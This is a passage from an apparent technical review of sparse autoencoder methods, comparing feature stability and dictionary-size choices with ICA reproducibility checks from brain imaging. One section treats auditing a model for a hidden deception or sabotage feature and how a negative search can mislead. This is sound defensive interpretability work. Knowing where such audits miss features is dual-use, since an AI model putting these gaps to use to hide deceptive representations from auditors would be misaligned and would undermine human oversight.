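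The proof in the paper uses two features at right angles, each with strength 1, and the SAE can use only one feature per sample. Suppose the first feature is active alone in 40% of samples, both are active in another 40%, and neither is active in the rest. A correct dictionary reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses one of the two features in the second group, so the average squared error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the first feature's direction turns halfway towards the second, the error is 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second, and the average falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Training to reduce this error therefore moves the dictionary away from the correct one.

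Features that rarely occur together also mix, but with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature that includes a negative Harry Potter component. Turning such a feature up or down, as auditors do to test causation, would change the model's representation of both French poetry and Harry Potter.

The right level for a real model is unknown, so they proposed an indirect measure. Mixed features share ingredients, which makes their directions more alike. The measure is the average similarity over all pairs of features, ignoring sign:

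c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

On the artificial data, c was lowest when the sparsity level was correct. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c rose sharply when fewer than about 200 features were active. Classifiers built on a few features also worked best near that level. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features.

This is good evidence that very low levels do damage, but it doesn't establish 200 as the right number. On one Gemma layer, c was almost flat over a wide range, and the researchers trust it more for ruling out levels that are clearly too low. They also found signs that at 750 active features, some features had become cleaner and others more mixed, so one level may not suit a whole dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, the cleanest first-letter features came from SAEs with about 25 to 100 active features. Raising the level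 can also make features less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the share of features that almost never returned with a new seed rose from 5.3% to 11.8%.

The two settings also depend on each other. With only 25 features for the 50 in the artificial data, the best sparsity level dropped from 11 to about 7.6, and some mixing remained even at that level. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this second cause of mixing, a dictionary that is too small. They added 64 new features to trained SAEs, continued the training, and measured how far the old features shifted along the directions of the new ones. A large shift means the old features had contained pieces of concepts that had no feature of their own. The shift was much smaller in large dictionaries but still exceeded chance in every SAE they tested, from 128 to 65,536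 features.

Enlarging the dictionary therefore tends to reduce this mixing but increase absorption, while shrinking it tends to do the opposite.

### Several sizes in one dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to avoid that choice. The features have a fixed order, and the SAE has to rebuild the activations several times, first with a short list of features and then with longer ones. If ĥₘ is the version rebuilt from the first m features, the main part of the loss is

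loss = sum of ‖h − ĥₘ‖² over the chosen values of m

Bussmann and colleagues used five nested dictionaries, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the model's activations without the later ones, so they tend to represent broad concepts. A feature for "starts with S" has to activate on "short" too, because the smaller dictionary doesn't include the later feature for that word.

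They compared this design with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active on average.

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. They also scored better at isolating single concepts, although one of the two tests for this was targeted probe perturbation, which Chanin later found unreliable. The absorption result is more convincing because it is so large and spelling has objectively correct answers.

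In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one that responded to female words and names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 also had a feature for "Lily", but its general feature still responded to the name.

*Feature Hedging* raises the main objection, which is that the inner lists act as small dictionaries and small dictionaries mix correlated concepts, so the design reduces absorption but increases mixing. Mixing adds some of the narrow concept to the broad feature and absorption subtracts it, so the researchers gave the inner lists less weight in the loss, hoping that the two errors would cancel. With each list weighted at about 0.75 times the next longer one, the SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka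 SAE on several benchmarks, but neither problem disappeared. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features in another training run or at another sparsity level.

A Matryoshka SAE is probably a better first choice for an auditor than an ordinary SAE of the same size, but the auditor still needs to look at a second dictionary.

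### Which brain-imaging criteria still work

The formulas that brain researchers use to count components cannot be used to set the size of a dictionary. They count the directions in which variance exceeds the noise level, so they can never give more features than the layer has dimensions.

The formulas can fail badly on the earlier example of three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the three features are active independently, equally often and equally strongly, the variance is the same in every direction, so both eigenvalues are equal. AIC and MDL treat equal eigenvalues as pure noise, so they would select no components even though there are three features.

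MDL is based on the idea that the best description of the data is the shortest one. That idea does not depend on eigenvalues, and other researchers have built a version of MDL for SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this version can compare only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it cannot be used to choose a sparsity level for a given dictionary size.

There is also a more basic difference. When a dictionary has more features than dimensions, different combinations of features can add up to the same activations, even if the dictionary itself is correct. A theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad guarantees that a combination is the sparsest possible, and the only one that sparse, if the number of active features is below

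(1 + 1/μ) / 2

where μ is the highest similarity between any two features, ignoring sign. For the three arrows, μ is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers one active feature but not two. The GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues had 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Geometry then forces μ to be at least 0.035, which puts the limit at 14 active features or fewer, and these dictionaries used 64. The theorem covers the worst case, so going over the limit doesn't prove that a dictionary is ambiguous, but SAE users have no general guarantee of a unique answer.

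The practical methods of brain imaging transfer to SAEs better than its formulas do. Reporting results at several dictionary sizes is as useful here as it was for brain networks that vanish at one model order and return at the next. An auditor could also adapt Majeed and Avison's artificial brain response by adding a known direction to a small share of a model's activations, training the SAE on the result, and checking whether a feature for that direction appears. Repeating this with weaker or rarer additions would show what the dictionary is likely to miss. The additions should sometimes coincide with a broader concept that the model already represents, because absorption happens only when one concept comes with another.

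### "No deception feature was found"

A short calculation shows how much weight this sentence carries. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model represents deception, and let r be the share of known concepts that the same search finds. If the search comes up empty, the probability becomes

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose p is 50%. If r is 9%, as it was on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability only to 48%. If r is 50%, the probability falls to 33%, and if r is 90%, it falls to 9%. Without an estimate of r, a reader can't tell which case applies.

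To estimate r, an auditor needs concepts that the model certainly uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) show one way to find them in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They computed a direction for "the answer is Mary" by averaging the activations over all sentences with that answer and subtracting the average over all sentences. They then tested whether an SAE's features could serve the same purposes as these directions, including changing the name encoded in the model's activations. Some SAEs trained on such sentences did about as well. Makelov and colleagues note that the method can take a lot of effort for each task, because someone has to work out which concepts matter.

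The test concepts also have to resemble deception. Names and first letters are common and easy to define, while deception is rarer and depends on context, so a recovery rate measured on names would probably be too optimistic. Rare but well-defined concepts, such as sarcasm or a character's false belief, would make a fairer test. The test also needs a reasonable number of concepts, because even if a search found 20 out of 20, the true recovery rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

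A search may also find no feature because the auditor looked in the wrong layer. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers can help check this. If the probe separates the two kinds of answer but no feature does, the layer contains the information and the dictionary has missed it or spread it over many features. If the probe also fails, the auditor should try other layers before drawing any conclusion about the model. The robot study similarly left out one part of a model because a linear probe there recovered only 7 of 21 concepts.

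Searching a second dictionary guards against an unlucky choice of size, provided the auditor doesn't pick it after seeing the results. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) set a rule in advance for choosing a second sparse autoencoder for each model. It had to be at the same place in the model, with a different dictionary size and the closest available sparsity level, as long as its reconstruction error was below a fixed limit. Failing to find a concept in either dictionary is still weaker evidence of its absence than it seems, because a concept too rare for one dictionary is likely to be too rare for the other.

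An auditor could then write, for example: "We searched two dictionaries, of 16,000 and 65,000 features, with about 200 active at a time. We found features for 18 of 20 comparable concepts. A probe for deception did no better than chance at any of the six layers we tried, and no feature distinguished deceptive answers from honest ones in any of our five categories of deception." Readers could then judge roughly how much weight to give the negative finding, and object to the choice of concepts or categories.

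## How did brain imaging check that a component would come back?

ICA can give different components when it is rerun on the same data, which *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI* calls a generally acknowledged drawback of the method. Brain researchers responded by running the analysis many times and keeping the components that came back. Their methods change different things between runs, so "stable" means something different in each.

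### Why two runs disagree

In *ICASSO* (2003), Himberg and Hyvärinen distinguished two reasons a component might not come back. The algorithm starts from a random point, and the sample is finite. They added that no real recording fits the ICA model exactly, so several different sets of components may be equally good, for example when two sources are nearly Gaussian. A better algorithm would not help then, because there is no single best answer.

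Pendse, Borsook and Becerra (2011), in *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection*, also blame a model order that is too high, because splitting a component makes the estimates of both parts noisier. They add that ICA algorithms approximate independence in different ways, so two algorithms can disagree on the same data, which repeated runs of just one would not reveal.

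To test whether a component depends on the particular sample, researchers often use bootstrapping, which draws data points at random from the original dataset to make a new one of the same size. Some data points then appear several times and others not at all.

### How Icasso works

Himberg and Hyvärinen's program, Icasso, works as follows:

1. Run ICA many times. The analyst can change the starting point, the bootstrap sample or both.
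2. Correlate every component with every other one, across all the runs. The similarity σᵢⱼ of components i and j is the absolute value of their correlation, because the sign of a component is arbitrary.
3. Group the components. Each one begins as its own cluster, and the program keeps merging the two clusters whose members are most similar on average (average linkage). It stops at the number of clusters that the analyst wants, which is usually the model order.
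4. Give each cluster a score, the cluster quality index (Iq).
5. Keep the central member of each cluster, which is the one most similar to all the others.

For a cluster C, with C′ standing for all the components outside it, the score is

Iq(C) = (average of σᵢⱼ with i and j both in C) − (average of σᵢⱼ with i in C and j in C′)

It equals 1 if all the members are identical and none of them correlates with anything outside the cluster.

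Suppose three runs on the same data each return three components, A, B and C. A is the same in every run. B and C are the same in runs 1 and 2, but in run 3 they are rotated into each other by 30 degrees. B₃ then correlates with B₁ at cos 30°, or 0.87, and with C₁ at sin 30°, or 0.5 (ignoring sign).

| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | A₁, A₂, A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
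| B₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B₃ | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The nine similarities within the B cluster average 0.94. The 18 similarities between that cluster and the other components sum to 2, an average of 0.11. Subtracting the second average from the first gives B an Iq of 0.83. C has the same Iq by symmetry, and A has an Iq of 1. B₁ and B₂ tie as the central member of the B cluster, so Icasso would keep one of them and drop the version from run 3.

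The Iq score measures how tight a cluster is, but not how many runs contributed to it. A cluster with a single member has a perfect average similarity within itself, so its Iq can be close to 1 even though the component appeared only once. The analyst therefore has to check the size of each cluster as well. Icasso also allows a cluster to contain two components from the same run, which is why Pendse and colleagues consider it unsuitable for comparing different people unless it is modified.

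### Eye movements, a heartbeat and a digital watch

Himberg and Hyvärinen tested Icasso on about two minutes of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields outside the head. The recording had 122 channels and 17,730 time points, and PCA reduced it to 20 dimensions. Fifteen runs from random starting points gave 300 components, which Icasso sorted into 20 clusters. Earlier studies of the same recording had already identified some of the sources.

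| Rank by Iq | Source |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | eye movements |
| 3 | heartbeat |
| 4 | unknown |
| 5 and 6 | muscles used in biting |
| 7 | a digital watch |
| 8 to 11 | unknown |

The scores fell noticeably after the first 11 clusters. When Himberg and Hyvärinen repeated the whole procedure, including runs with bootstrapping and a different measure of non-Gaussianity, the same four components always ranked in the top four. The next seven usually stayed in the top 11, though the biting components became less stable.

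Six of the seven most stable components had known sources other than brain activity. A heartbeat or a watch produces a strong, distinctive signal, so ICA can probably find it from almost any starting point. Himberg and Hyvärinen called it "quite reasonable" that the known artifacts ranked highest for stability.

They found the fourth component "extremely interesting" because it was so stable and had no known physiological explanation. It might have come from a brain rhythm or another device in the room. Its score shows that the data determine the component well, which is a good reason to investigate it, but the score does not show where the signal came from.

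Low stability is ambiguous too. The biting components became less stable under some settings, even though the muscles really had been active.

Himberg and Hyvärinen left the number of clusters in Icasso for the user to choose. In the test, they also tried five formulas for setting it. Three gave 9, 12 and 21 in one run, and the other two gave 2 in every experiment.

### One component from every run

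RAICAR (Ranking and Averaging Independent Component Analysis by Reproducibility) takes exactly one component from each run, so a set can't look stable merely because it is small. Pendse and colleagues describe how it matches components:

1. Correlate the components of every pair of runs, ignoring the sign.
2. Find the highest correlation anywhere. Those two components start a set.
3. Add the best match from each of the other runs.
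4. Remove the whole set and start again with what is left.

The reproducibility of a set is the average correlation over all pairs of its members. In the example above, B would score (1 + 0.87 + 0.87)/3, or 0.91. *An algorithm for separation of mixed sparse and Gaussian sources* notes that some versions average only the correlations above a threshold, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

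RAICAR assumes that every component has a counterpart in every run. If a run has no counterpart, RAICAR adds an unrelated component to the set of matches instead, which lowers the set's score.

Researchers still have to choose a cutoff for the score. *The human vestibular cortex*, a study of the brain areas that handle balance, ran ICA 30 times and used the default cutoff, a correlation of 0.5. Pendse and colleagues object that users have set these cutoffs arbitrarily or "by eye". They also found that components are much more reproducible across repeated runs on one person than across people, so no single cutoff suits both.

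RAICAR-N, a version of RAICAR, compares each component's reproducibility score with chance. It pools the components from all the runs, randomly regroups them into artificial runs, and repeats the matching. After many rounds, the p-value of a real component is the share of artificial scores at least as high as its own.

Pendse and colleagues tried this on scans of 23 people at rest. When they ran ICA once per person, four well-known networks were reproducible at the 5% level. They then drew 50 random groups of five people and ran ICA on each group. This time, eight well-known networks met the same threshold, along with six that researchers had seldom reported.

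The larger amount of data in each run probably explains part of the improvement. But two random groups of five from the same 23 people share about one person on average, so the groups were not independent samples. The 14 networks are reproducible among these 23 people, which is weaker evidence that they would appear in 23 others.

### Testing across people

Hyvärinen asked how similar two components must be before chance becomes an implausible explanation. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, extended an earlier version of a statistical test for this, known as ISCTEST, to the spatial maps that ICA finds in fMRI. The analyst runs ICA separately on each person's data, and a component counts as significant if it appears in sufficiently similar form in at least two people.

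The null hypothesis is that any similarity between different people's components is due to chance. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar considered two ways this could happen. The algorithm could have failed completely, so that each person's components are a random rotation of the whitened data. Or the brains could have nothing in common, so that each person's maps are random patterns that are as smooth as real ones.

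The smoothness matters because two smooth maps can easily resemble each other by accident. The test allows for this by estimating an effective dimension from the data:

ñ = 1 / (average of γ²)

Here γ is the correlation between components from two different people, and the average covers all such pairs. Under the null hypothesis, γ² roughly follows a beta distribution with parameters ½ and (ñ − 1)/2, which gives a p-value for each match. For fMRI, ñ is typically in the hundreds, although a scan has many thousands of voxels. With ten people, 48 components each and an ñ of 200, two components would need a correlation of about 0.35 to start a cluster at the 5% level.

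That level is the probability of forming even one false cluster, and the test enforces it by dividing 5% by the number of comparisons. The rule for adding more people to a cluster limits the share of wrong members. It is more lenient because one wrong member is a less serious error than a cluster that doesn't exist.

In simulations with 12 people and both limits set at 10%, the share of wrong members always stayed below the limit. The rate of false clusters often reached 10%, and rose to 15% when the noise had more extreme values than the test is designed for.

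Hyvärinen and Ramkumar then tested real scans of ten healthy people at rest. The results below use the 5% level and a strict rule that a new component must match every existing member of a cluster to join it.

| Components per person | Clusters | Share of components in a cluster | Average number of people per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 30% | 4.2 |
| 48 | 36 | 31% | 4.1 |
| 75 | 93 | 49% | 3.9 |

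With 48 components per person, over two thirds of the components had no significant counterpart in anyone else, and few appeared in more than half of the group. Even the clusters that matched well-known movement and hearing areas included components from only six and five people, respectively. With 75 components per person, there were 93 clusters, so nobody could have had a component in every cluster.

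Hyvärinen and Ramkumar suspected that components differed between people partly because of the algorithm, and not only because brains differ. If each run returns only some of the components it could find, two people with the same network may fail to match by chance.

In *ISCTEST*, the web page that distributes the code, Hyvärinen tells users not to combine the test with Icasso, which rules out running Icasso on each person first as a solution. The likely reason is that the test assumes that one person's components are exactly uncorrelated, and Icasso's central members may not be, because they can come from different runs.

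ISCTEST assumes that a real component will occur in more than one dataset, so a network that only one patient has would fail the test across people even if it were real. The same code can compare several sessions from one person, or two halves of a single dataset, where such a network could pass.

The test also does not distinguish brain activity from artifacts. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar report that artifacts sometimes formed consistent clusters, and they knew of no evidence that artifacts were systematically more or less consistent than brain activity. Comparing people would not remove heartbeat artifacts, for example, because everyone has a heartbeat. Separating artifacts from brain signals requires other methods, such as automatic classifiers.

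### Fixing the components in advance

All these methods have to work out which components match. Template-guided ICA avoids the problem by starting from a fixed set of maps. For each new scan, the algorithm looks for components that are independent and close to the maps in the template. *A novel framework to quantify dynamic convergence and divergence* (2026), a study of four psychiatric disorders, used a popular version called NeuroMark because ordinary ICA returns components in an arbitrary order, which makes studies hard to compare.

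*Path analysis*, a study of schizophrenia, describes how researchers built the NeuroMark template. They ran ICA with 100 components on two collections of scans, one from 823 healthy people and the other from 1,005. They kept the components whose maps correlated at 0.4 or more between the collections, and five neuroscientists identified and labelled the networks. The original template has 53 networks.

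Comparing two separate collections is a serious test of reproducibility, and these include more people than most ICA studies could recruit. The cutoff is fairly loose, however, since two maps that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance.

The method is designed to return every component in the template, so finding all 53 in a new scan is not evidence that the person has 53 such networks. It also assumes that the template suits the people being scanned, which is a substantial assumption when the template comes from healthy volunteers and the study is about patients. The maps can adapt to each person to some extent, but a network that only patients have would never appear.

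### Where 0.8 and 0.9 came from

Icasso's users often accept a component if its Iq is above 0.8 or 0.9. Himberg and Hyvärinen did not propose either threshold. They ranked the clusters, looked for a sudden drop in the scores and examined a plot of the clusters. Helsinki University of Technology's page for the software, *Icasso*, describes it as "an explorative visualization method".

The cutoffs seem to have spread by citation. Smart, Yttredahl and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, mention 0.8 as a threshold for reliable components and cite two earlier studies that used it. *Symmetric data-driven fusion of diffusion tensor MRI* chose 0.90 on the grounds that most studies use a cutoff between 0.8 and 0.9. Wylie and colleagues describe a different convention, that the average Iq over all components should exceed 0.9.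 An average is easier to satisfy because many stable components can offset a few unstable ones.

None of these thresholds comes with an estimate of how often an unreliable component would pass, and nobody seems to have derived 0.8 or 0.9 from an acceptable error rate. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar complained more generally that ICA users rely on "arbitrary thresholds with weak statistical justification".

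A calculation suggests that a threshold of 0.8 is lenient. Suppose that ICA extracts 20 components, and 18 of them are identical in every run. The other two come out one way in half of the runs and rotated by 45 degrees in the plane they span in the other half. This is the largest possible disagreement between two solutions in that plane, since a rotation of 90 degrees only swaps the components. Yet the average similarity is 0.85 within each of the two clusters and 0.02 to everything else, so both clusters score 0.83 (0.85 minus 0.02) and pass.

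A fixed cutoff also becomes easier to pass as the model order rises. In the earlier example with three components, B scored 0.83. If the same disagreement occurred among 20 components, and the additional ones were perfectly stable, B would score 0.93 because they would pull the average similarity outside the cluster towards zero.

Replacing the cutoff with a significance test does not necessarily help. Wylie and colleagues tested their scores by shuffling components between clusters, and every component at every model order from 2 to 300 was significant at p < 0.001, including the one with an Iq of only 0.66. Repeated analyses of largely the same data will nearly always agree better than chance, so the degree of agreement is more useful than its significance.

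Wylie and colleagues found that 20 resamples were enough to estimate the typical scores in a decomposition, but not the lowest score. Researchers who use 20 resamples may therefore misjudge the components that a cutoff is meant to catch.

### How often do researchers check?

There seems to be no survey of how many published ICA studies test stability. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar wrote in 2013 that researchers had not widely adopted significance tests for components. *Neural Modulation in Aversive Emotion Processing* used the popular GIFT software and describes Icasso as "an optional step" in it.

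Studies that do check differ greatly in the details. The table includes two studies mentioned earlier, *Altered Functional Connectivity between Emotional and Cognitive Resting State Networks* on bipolar disorder and *Dynamic interactions of the cortical networks during thought suppression*, and a 2025 study, *Explaining cognitive function in multiple sclerosis*.

| Study | Icasso runs | What changed between runs | Scores or cutoff |
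|---|---|---|---|
| *Altered Functional Connectivity* | 20 | starting point | all 40 components above 0.8 |
| *Dynamic interactions* | 10 | starting point and data | – |
| Smart and colleagues | 20 | starting point | all 3 components above 0.95 |
| Wylie and colleagues | 50 | people included | median above 0.95 |
| *Symmetric data-driven fusion* | 500 | starting point | cutoff of 0.90 |
| *Explaining cognitive function* | 20 | starting point | – |

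Four of the six changed only the starting point, so they tested the algorithm and not the sample. Five hundred random starts on the same scans show very precisely how much the algorithm's results vary, but not whether the components would return in other people. *Explaining cognitive function in multiple sclerosis* nevertheless describes using 20 random starts and choosing the run closest to the average as ensuring that the method generalizes.

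Smart and colleagues were more careful. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer, to measure a type of opioid receptor in the brains of 23 people, ten of whom had depression. ICA on the individual voxels gave the three components in the table, with scores above 0.95. ICA on the same scans, averaged within 49 brain regions, also gave three components. One of these regional components had a correlation of −0.85 with the severity of the patients' depression.

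The most similar voxel component correlated with it at only 0.28 across the 49 regions. That component correlated with severity at −0.59, which was not statistically significant with ten patients. The voxel components barely changed between random starts, but preparing the same scans differently produced a substantially different map and a weaker result. Smart and colleagues called their components preliminary until someone could test them in an independent dataset, and they knew of none at the time.

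## Do the features of a sparse autoencoder come back when it is retrained?

Many features do not come back. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data, changing only the random seed. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42%.

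### Deciding that two features are the same

These percentages depend on a matching rule, because the order of features in a dictionary is as arbitrary as the order of components in ICA. Each feature also has two directions to compare, one in the encoder (a row of E) and one in the decoder (a column of D). Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries as follows:

1. Pair the features one to one so that the average cosine similarity of their decoder directions is as high as possible.
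2. Pair them again using the encoder directions.
3. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far closer than chance would produce but still allows large differences. For example, a feature halfway between two retrained features at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it could match both even though they have nothing in common.

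On Pythia, features with the same partner in both pairings had an average similarity of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33. The higher average is barely above the cutoff, so a stricter or looser cutoff would probably change the 42% figure considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cutoff on GPT-2 and found that raising it lowered the share of stable features in every type of SAE but didn't change the ranking of the types. The one-to-one requirement matters much less, since both studies got nearly the same matches when they took the most similar feature in the other dictionary.

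The labels suggest that 0.7 is a sensible cutoff. In one pair with a similarity of 0.75, a language model described both features as responding to percent signs. In a pair with a similarity of 0.44, one feature responded to abbreviated names in legal citations and the other to punctuation marks.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match each time, only about 1% would miss all eight (0.58⁸ = 0.013). So some features must be much more likely to return than others.

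A feature can have a good label and still be unreliable. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. An auditor who trains one SAE will probably miss some features that are as easy to interpret as the ones they find.

Longer training raised the share of common features, but larger dictionaries and a higher number of active features lowered it. This is awkward for an auditor, because the last two changes can make a dictionary more complete and its features less mixed.

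### Ninety-six SAEs for one layer

To measure reliability feature by feature, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each one saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the reappearance rate:

rate = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at a cosine of 0.7 or more) / 95

This rate, unlike Icasso's Iq, counts the runs in which a feature appears. The average was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs shared about three quarters of their features. This is much higher than the 42% on Pythia, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model was different and the rule did not use the encoder.

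About 52% of the features returned in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. Another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting. With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Stable and unstable features had different labels. Unstable features tended to respond to the letters in a word, such as "Tor" at the start, while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 identified a feature's group from its label alone 88% of the time. The labelling model's score is a poorer guide to stability, because SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also received labels that scored well, though few of their features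 came back.

The team also tested how much each group matters by masking features, which means setting their activity to zero. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the team masked four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Masking the unstable features still made the SAE's reconstruction only slightly worse, while masking the stable ones made it much worse. The result was similar when the team put the reconstructed activations back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

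This is good evidence that unstable features matter little on average. But an auditor may be looking for behaviour that ordinary text rarely evokes. A feature for sabotage could have almost no effect on the average and still be crucial in the few conversations where it is active. Some of the features with the largest effects are also unstable. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that about 47 of the 50 most important features in their GPT-2 SAEs did not return, and traced this to a few extremely large activation values.

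Stability depended heavily on the type of SAE. The table compares four types at similar sparsity levels. HierarchicalTopK is a version of TopK that has to rebuild the activations well at several sparsity levels at once.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Almost never return | Nearly always return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
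| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but explained the least variance. An auditor who chose by reconstruction alone would have picked the TopK SAE, which explained the most variance but was the least stable.

### A stable plane with unstable axes

When a feature fails to return, the other dictionary may not capture that part of the model's activity, or it may describe the same part using different directions. For example, two different pairs of directions can describe the same plane.

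Suppose something a model represents varies in two dimensions, like a position on a map. One SAE learns the features "east" and "north", and another learns "north-east" and "north-west". For a point 1 unit east and 3 units north, the first SAE has activities of 1 and 3, and the second has 2.83 and 1.41. Both rebuild the point exactly with two active features, so TopK training doesn't favor either pair, and retraining can find the same plane with different axes. A ReLU SAE also penalizes total activity, which is 4 for the first pair and 4.24 for the second. Such preferences may help explain why ReLU SAEs are more stable.

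North and north-east have a cosine of 0.71, so the usual rule would still count them as a match. In three dimensions, the rule can fail completely. Take three old axes at right angles, and three new ones with these weights on the old ones:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The new axes are also at right angles to each other and span the same space. But no new axis has a cosine above 0.67 with any old one, so every feature would count as lost even though the space was fully recovered.

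Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. The features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, though the region they spanned was clearly more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

The unstable features of GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of another. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features by their direction worked about as well on the other SAEs.

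But the shared region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By the team's measure, the unstable features spanned the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. Knowing that a feature lies somewhere in a region that large gives very little information about it. The team also acknowledges that unstable features in a real model may have other causes.

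An auditor would need a much smaller subspace, such as one spanned by a few related features that replace one another from run to run. If that subspace came back when the SAE was retrained with new seeds, the auditor could make some claims that don't depend on the choice of axes. In the map example, the distance from the origin is √10 in both SAEs, so the auditor could report how strongly the model uses the plane on different prompts. Removing the whole plane from the activations would have the same effect in both SAEs.

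Removing only one feature would give different results for the two SAEs. Removing "north" from the first leaves 1 unit east, while removing "north-east" from the second leaves 1.41 units north-west. If removing "north" changed the model's behaviour, the auditor could say that activity in the plane affects the behaviour, but not that the model has a separate concept of north.

### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

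Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries stable by tying their features to real activations. They worked on vision models, which process images. An ordinary SAE can learn any direction as a feature, but an archetypal SAE builds its dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

where each row of D is one feature. C is a fixed list of typical activations, which the team made by sorting the data into 32,000 clusters and taking the centre of each. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to 1, so every feature starts from a weighted average of these centres. Λ lets each feature move a limited distance away from that average.

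On the image model DINOv2, matched features from different runs of a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.54. The archetypal version raised this to 0.93 and explained almost as much variance (89.3% versus 89.5%).

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation for the improvement, which is that all the archetypal runs began with the same dictionary. The cluster centres were the same for every seed, and W started as the identity matrix, which makes each feature equal to one of the centres. The ordinary SAEs began with different random dictionaries. The high score meant that the archetypal runs had stayed close together, and was not evidence that training would bring different dictionaries together.

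Brzozowski and Chung tested for this by training archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from different starting dictionaries. They measured the distance between runs as 1 minus the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest counterpart, averaged over the dictionary. This distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs also started far apart, but their distance fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint appears to have slowed convergence.

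They also gave ordinary TopK SAEs the shared starting dictionary. The distances below come from one-to-one matching, and lower values mean more stable features.

| SAE and starting dictionary | Distance, images | Distance, text | Variance explained, images | Variance explained, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 57.3% | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared | 0.243 | 0.170 | 54.2% | 75.8% |
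| Ordinary, shared | 0.068 | 0.112 | 57.0% | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most stable on both images and text, and it explained more variance than the archetypal SAE. The shared start was therefore enough to produce this stability without an archetypal constraint.

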